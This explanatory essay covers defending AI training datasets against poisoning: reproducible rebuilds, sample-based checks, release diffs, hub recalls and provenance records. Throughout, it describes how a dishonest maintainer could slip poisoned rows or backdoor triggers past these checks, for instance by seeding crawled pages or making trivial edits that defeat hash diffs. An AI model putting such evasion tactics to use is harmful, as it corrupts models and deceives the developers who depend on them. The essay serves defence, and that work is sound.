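A filtered dataset is easier to rebuild than a model. For example, the maintainers of a dataset with 10 million rows of Common Crawl text might publish the rows, the filtering code, its settings and the name of the crawl. Ada and Ben, who have no connection with the project, could each download the crawl from its original source, run the code on their own computers, hash every row and compare the hashes with those of the released rows.

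Ada's rebuild lacks 2,000 of the published rows and Ben's lacks 2,100. Neither number is alarming, because the filter scores each page with a small model, and different processors can round the scores differently. But 1,400 rows are missing from both rebuilds, so Ada and Ben look those up in the crawl.

| What they find for the 1,400 rows | Rows |
|---|---|
| The same text, with a score almost exactly at the filter's cut-off | 1,150 |
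| A page that exists in the crawl, but without one paragraph of the published text | 70 |
| No such page in the crawl | 180 |

The published code does not explain the last 250 rows. At five seconds each, Ada and Ben could read all 1,400 in about two hours. A reviewer who read 1,000 random rows from the full dataset would have had a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one of the 250.

The figures are invented, and the result would not prove that anyone was dishonest, because the maintainers might have corrected some rows by hand or run an older version of the code. Ada and Ben can ask for the missing step and run it themselves. A hostile maintainer would then need a believable rule that produces exactly those 250 rows, which is much harder to come up with than a vague excuse about a formatting mistake. Ada and Ben should look for rows that appear in both rebuilds but not in the release, since a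 maintainer can also do harm by deleting clean examples.

Rebuilding would miss poison that was already in the crawl. A maintainer could put pages on the web, wait for Common Crawl to collect them, and write a filter that lets them through. Both rebuilds would match the release. But the maintainer could no longer edit rows directly. They would have to plant pages as an outsider does, and the filter rule that helped them would be public.

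### What gets in the way

Software projects have shown that exact rebuilding can become routine. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that Debian, in its continuous tests, can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in a recent version byte for byte. They looked for the same property in quantized models, which are copies compressed by storing the numbers less precisely. Someone other than the original developer usually makes these copies, so the developer's signature doesn't cover them.

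Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in one popular format and found none that recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion, largely because the format has no field for compiler and processor settings. Better notes would solve much of the problem. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published details. When they added two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision of each part of certain models, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

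Liu and Tsai also tested whether a checker could accept small differences instead of requiring an exact match. Changes to up to 0.2% of the weights could then pass for ordinary variation, and one targeted edit escaped detection. An exact rebuild would catch a dishonest converter, but it would also reproduce any backdoor in the original model.

A dataset published as a list of links also soon becomes impossible to rebuild in full, because web pages vanish or change. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues rechecked the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A strict hash check would have discarded 1.8 million images, more than half of the original dataset, to keep out a few possible fakes.

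Text from a language model is also hard to reproduce, because models normally choose each word partly at random and providers retire old versions. The maintainers can save the model's raw answers, but outsiders then have to trust that record.

Copyright and privacy rules discourage maintainers from keeping public copies of the original pages. Someone who holds a private copy could publish its hash to support a complaint, but might not be allowed to publish the page itself.

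Cost is another obstacle. Carlini and colleagues describe Common Crawl as petabyte-sized, and downloading one petabyte over a one-gigabit connection would take about three months. Rebuilding a random part is much cheaper. Suppose a release consists of 1,000 files and a checker rebuilds 20 of them. If a maintainer has put one poisoned row in each of 250 files, the chance that the checker picks at least one of those files is:

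1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7%

If all 250 rows are in a single file, the chance is 2%. That would help the maintainer avoid this check, but someone who read the file closely would be far more likely to notice the poison. A project could use both checks, which would leave the maintainer no good way to arrange the rows.

### Checks that don't need a full rebuild

Users can compare a new release with an old copy by hashing each row of both and listing the hashes that are new. This works best if someone outside the project holds the old copy. A maintainer could obstruct the comparison by making a trivial change to every row, such as switching the style of quotation marks, which would change every hash. The reviewer would then have to standardise both versions before hashing them. A careful project would publish formatting changes and new content in separate releases and have a second person approve each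 one.

Developers can also wait before they adopt a release. A one-week delay would have avoided the malicious versions of chalk, debug and axios, which were gone within hours, but not those of XZ Utils or event-stream, which lasted for weeks. Waiting helps only if somebody examines the release in the meantime, so it would achieve nothing if every developer waited for others to test a new dataset. Few datasets have editors who check changes constantly, as Wikipedia does. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding a Wikipedia snapshot back for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits already undone from 50% to 90%.

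A developer could instead test the changed portion of a dataset by training one small model on the old version and another on the new version, then comparing their answers. The second model should be trained on the new rows together with the old ones, because Clarke and colleagues found that some poison takes effect only when clean examples are present. The comparison might reveal a broad shift in the opinions the model expresses, but it would probably miss a backdoor if the developer didn't know its trigger.

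The list of changed rows can suggest triggers to test. A strange phrase that appears in 250 new rows and nowhere else is worth testing. A common name or an ordinary request would be much harder to pick out, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments the natural trigger worked best.

### Can a hub recall a poisoned dataset?

A hub can disable a dataset's page within minutes, but this stops only new downloads from that address. No hub is publicly known to have a procedure for recalling a dataset and warning everyone who used it. Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly after the July 2026 intrusion, but the concern was stolen data and credentials rather than poisoned downloads.

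The hub would first have to find the affected models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% listed a training dataset. If 1,000 models had been trained on a poisoned dataset and 7.1% of them listed it, a search of the labels would find 71. People also build new models from existing ones, but only 29.6% of models listed the model they were built from, so the hub would often miss models built from the affected ones.

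Better records of what goes into a model could help. An AI bill of materials lists a model's ingredients, such as its training data, base model and licence. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) generated these lists automatically from public repositories. The lists scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and the model descriptions supplied less than a fifth of the information expected. In the podcast, Maruseac describes a future in which every dataset and model carries a signed record of its origins. An OpenSSF tool called GUAC could then take the name of a bad dataset and list all the models that need retraining. Even then, a developer could lie about the training data and sign the false record.

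Developers seldom trace a model's ancestry. For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model further back than its immediate parent. When they suspected a flaw in a parent model, both groups relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on tracing its dependencies. Response rates were low, about 7% for publishers and 5% for users, and those who answered may well care more about the subject than most.

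A maintainer who discovered the poison could also publish the hashes of the bad rows. Developers who had kept their training data could search it for matches, and those who had noted the pinned revision could check even faster. Developers who had kept neither would find the text of the rows more useful, because it might reveal the trigger and let them test the finished model. But publishing the trigger would also tell everyone else how to activate the backdoor in models still in use. It would be safer to warn the developers privately first, as Freund did with the Linux distributions, but he knew whom to contact, and a dataset's maintainer may not know who trained on it.
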